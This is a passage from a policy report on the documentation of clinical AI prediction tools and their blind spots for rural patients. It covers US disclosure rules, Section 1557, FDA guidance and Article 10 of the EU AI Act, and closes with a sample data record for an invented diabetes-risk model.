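Without the federal requirement, a hospital can still ask for the same information in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends doing so at purchase and again with each update. But this works best for large customers. NRHA says rural facilities often lack the expertise and legal resources to check a vendor's claims, and the leverage to audit how vendors train their models. The repeal therefore leaves hospitals to obtain and check this information themselves, which the smallest ones are least able to do unless they buy as a group or use federal rural health money to bargain.

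Nonalgorithmic also draws on a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. People outside the program learned this only because the government kept records and a lawsuit forced their release. The example is a stronger argument for recording what a tool does in use than for source attributes, which mostly contain a developer's own description. A hospital needs both, because it cannot tell from a log of decisions which patients were missing from the training data.

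### Whether developers complete the records

Earlier voluntary standards had limited success. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) reviewed 152 papers on machine-learning prediction models and found that the median paper met 38.7% of the items in the original TRIPOD checklist. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) studied 12 models from the EHR company Epic and found that its documents covered a median of 39% of the applicable items in published reporting guidelines. Both studies predate the source attribute rule, so they reflect reporting without a legal requirement.

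A completed disclosure field can still give users little information. The EHR company EHRYourWay publishes attributes for its preventive care reminders, which follow clinical guidelines instead of learning from data. Under known limitations, it notes that "missing or incomplete data may affect accuracy". This is true of almost any clinical software and does not help a rural clinic work out which of its patients will miss a reminder, or how many. One vendor's entry is only an example, but it suggests that developers required to describe limitations should also have to provide numbers.

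Many of the objections to source attributes are about having 31 descriptions that few people read. A shorter record with a few figures for named groups would be quicker to read and harder to fill with general statements. But it could cost more to produce, because someone would have to measure those figures.

### Section 1557 and discrimination by decision tools

Many decision tools in EHRs fall outside Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review of medical devices. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the main remaining federal safeguard for those tools is the rule against discrimination under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act.

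The rule prohibits health providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools" on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination each poses. The rule does not apply directly to software developers.

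Rural residence is not a protected ground under Section 1557. If a model misses rural patients because they rarely see a doctor, the rule applies only if the harm also amounts to discrimination on a protected ground. Disability may be one such ground, since rural adults with disabilities are more likely than others to delay care for lack of transport. A hospital that found its model missing more cases among disabled patients would have a reason to act under Section 1557, wherever those patients lived.

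The duty to search for risky tools could also lead people to focus on the wrong variables. The invented network would have to consider age discrimination because its model uses age. But the search would miss a model that used only visit counts and past diagnoses, because neither is a listed characteristic, even if the visit counts made rural patients look healthy. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that model.

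When the health department issued the rule in 2024, it said that in judging whether a provider had made "reasonable efforts", it might consider the provider's size and resources and what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination. Source attributes were one way for a hospital to get that information. After the repeal, a small hospital may know less about its tools, and regulators may also expect less of it.

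### The FDA's guidance

The FDA regulates some prediction software as a medical device. Federal law exempts certain decision tools for clinicians, partly on the condition that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In its 2022 guidance on these tools, the FDA recommended describing the underlying data well enough for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their patients, and pointing out missing or unexpected inputs. The FDA replaced that guidance in January 2026 with a version that relaxed oversight of some tools, but the independent review condition remains in the law.

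An alert for missing inputs could catch an empty blood sugar field but not a missing diagnosis.

For AI that does count as a device, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 that covers the whole life of a product, including how developers collect data and test performance in different groups of patients. NRHA's February 2026 letter pointed out that the recommendations were not binding and asked for enforceable standards instead. FDA guidance generally sets out what the agency recommends, and developers may satisfy the law in another way. A device maker may therefore have good reason to report rural results, but the guidance does not require it to.

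### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to describing access-related gaps. Article 10 sets rules for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. Four of its provisions are especially relevant:

- **Article 10(2)(d)** covers the developer's assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Treating a missing diagnosis code as the absence of disease is an assumption of this kind.
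- **Article 10(2)(h)** requires developers to identify gaps or shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance with the Act, and ways to address them.
- **Article 10(3)** requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the system's purpose.
- **Article 10(4)** requires data to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system, to the extent that its purpose requires.

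The "geographical setting" in Article 10 can include rural areas, although the article does not mention them. A company that sold a model to clinics in northern Sweden would have to consider long journeys and scarce laboratories. If the company stated that its model was only for large city hospitals, Article 10(4) would require much less. A rural clinic could at least learn from that statement that the developer had not designed the model for its patients.

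Article 10 mainly covers how developers manage data, and a hospital does not automatically see the results. Article 13 covers what goes into the instructions for users, including, where appropriate, performance for specific groups and relevant information about the training data. Small companies must still provide technical documentation, but the Act lets them submit a simplified version.

As of December 2026, these rules do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a medical AI system is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, and the requirements for such systems start on August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2, 2028. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 10 would not apply to them directly.

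### A sample record

The invented network could put what it learned from checking its dataset into a record of about a page.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Set the order in which nurses call urban adults without diagnosed diabetes, by their risk of having type 2 diabetes in two years |
| People missing from the data | The requirement of two visits in a year removed 1,500 of 3,500 rural adults (43%) and 1,000 of 9,000 urban adults (11%) |
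| Missing test results | 55% of rural patients and 30% of urban patients have no blood sugar result |
| Missing diagnoses | The EHR contains 37% of estimated rural cases and 64% of urban cases. The rural figure could be 31% to 42%, depending on the health of people who declined a test |
| Likely causes | Clinics that test twice a week lack results for 69% of patients, compared with 38% at clinics that test daily. Rural patients make 2.4 visits a year and urban patients 5.1. The network has no claims for 300 uninsured rural patients |
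| Handling | Regression imputation fills in blood sugar. The model does not use counts of visits or diagnoses, or whether anyone ordered a test. It learned from EHR diagnoses, which remain incomplete |
| Source of outcomes for testing | EHR diagnoses, insurance claims, and home blood tests of 400 urban and 400 rural patients |
| Rural performance | Predicts 104 cases, when the estimate is 214. Flags 55 of 100 diagnosed cases (95% interval 45–65%) and 6 of 24 undiagnosed cases found by testing (12–45%) |
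| Urban performance | Predicts 456 cases, when the estimate is 748. Flags 420 of 600 diagnosed cases (66–74%) and 4 of 8 undiagnosed cases found by testing (22–78%) |
| Uses ruled out | Ranking rural patients, deciding that anyone does not need a test, dividing money or staff between clinics, and recalibrating to EHR diagnoses |
| Alternative for rural patients | Offer a blood test to everyone without a recent result, up to 2,600 people |
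| Reviewers | The network's medical director, a data analyst and a nurse from a rural clinic. The medical director can suspend the model |
| Next review | December 2027, or within 30 days if a clinic changes its testing days or the network changes its EHR |

The record limits the model to ranking patients by risk, even in the city. The model predicts only 61% of the estimated urban cases, so a nurse should not tell a patient with a predicted risk of 5% that this is his true risk. The ban on using the model to divide money between clinics matters because the model understates risk even more for rural patients.

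Another network could use the entry on causes to judge how far the findings apply to its own patients. If all its clinics tested blood every day, it might expect fewer missing results. It would still have to check whether its rural patients see a doctor half as often as its urban ones, because daily testing produces no results for people who never visit.

Most of the cost comes from the home blood tests, not the paperwork. A small developer that can't afford the tests could still fill in the other entries and write "not measured" beside missing diagnoses. A buyer would then know that the rural results are based only on recorded diagnoses. This note is more useful than a general warning about data quality and takes a minute to write.

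The network has time to offer the rural blood tests before the review date. If these find the expected 156 cases, the network can run its model on the same patients and measure sensitivity to within about 8 percentage points. The current estimate is based on 24 cases and has an interval of 12% to 45%. The reviewers could then decide whether to keep the ban on rural use or train a new model, using some of the test results as labels and the rest to check it.
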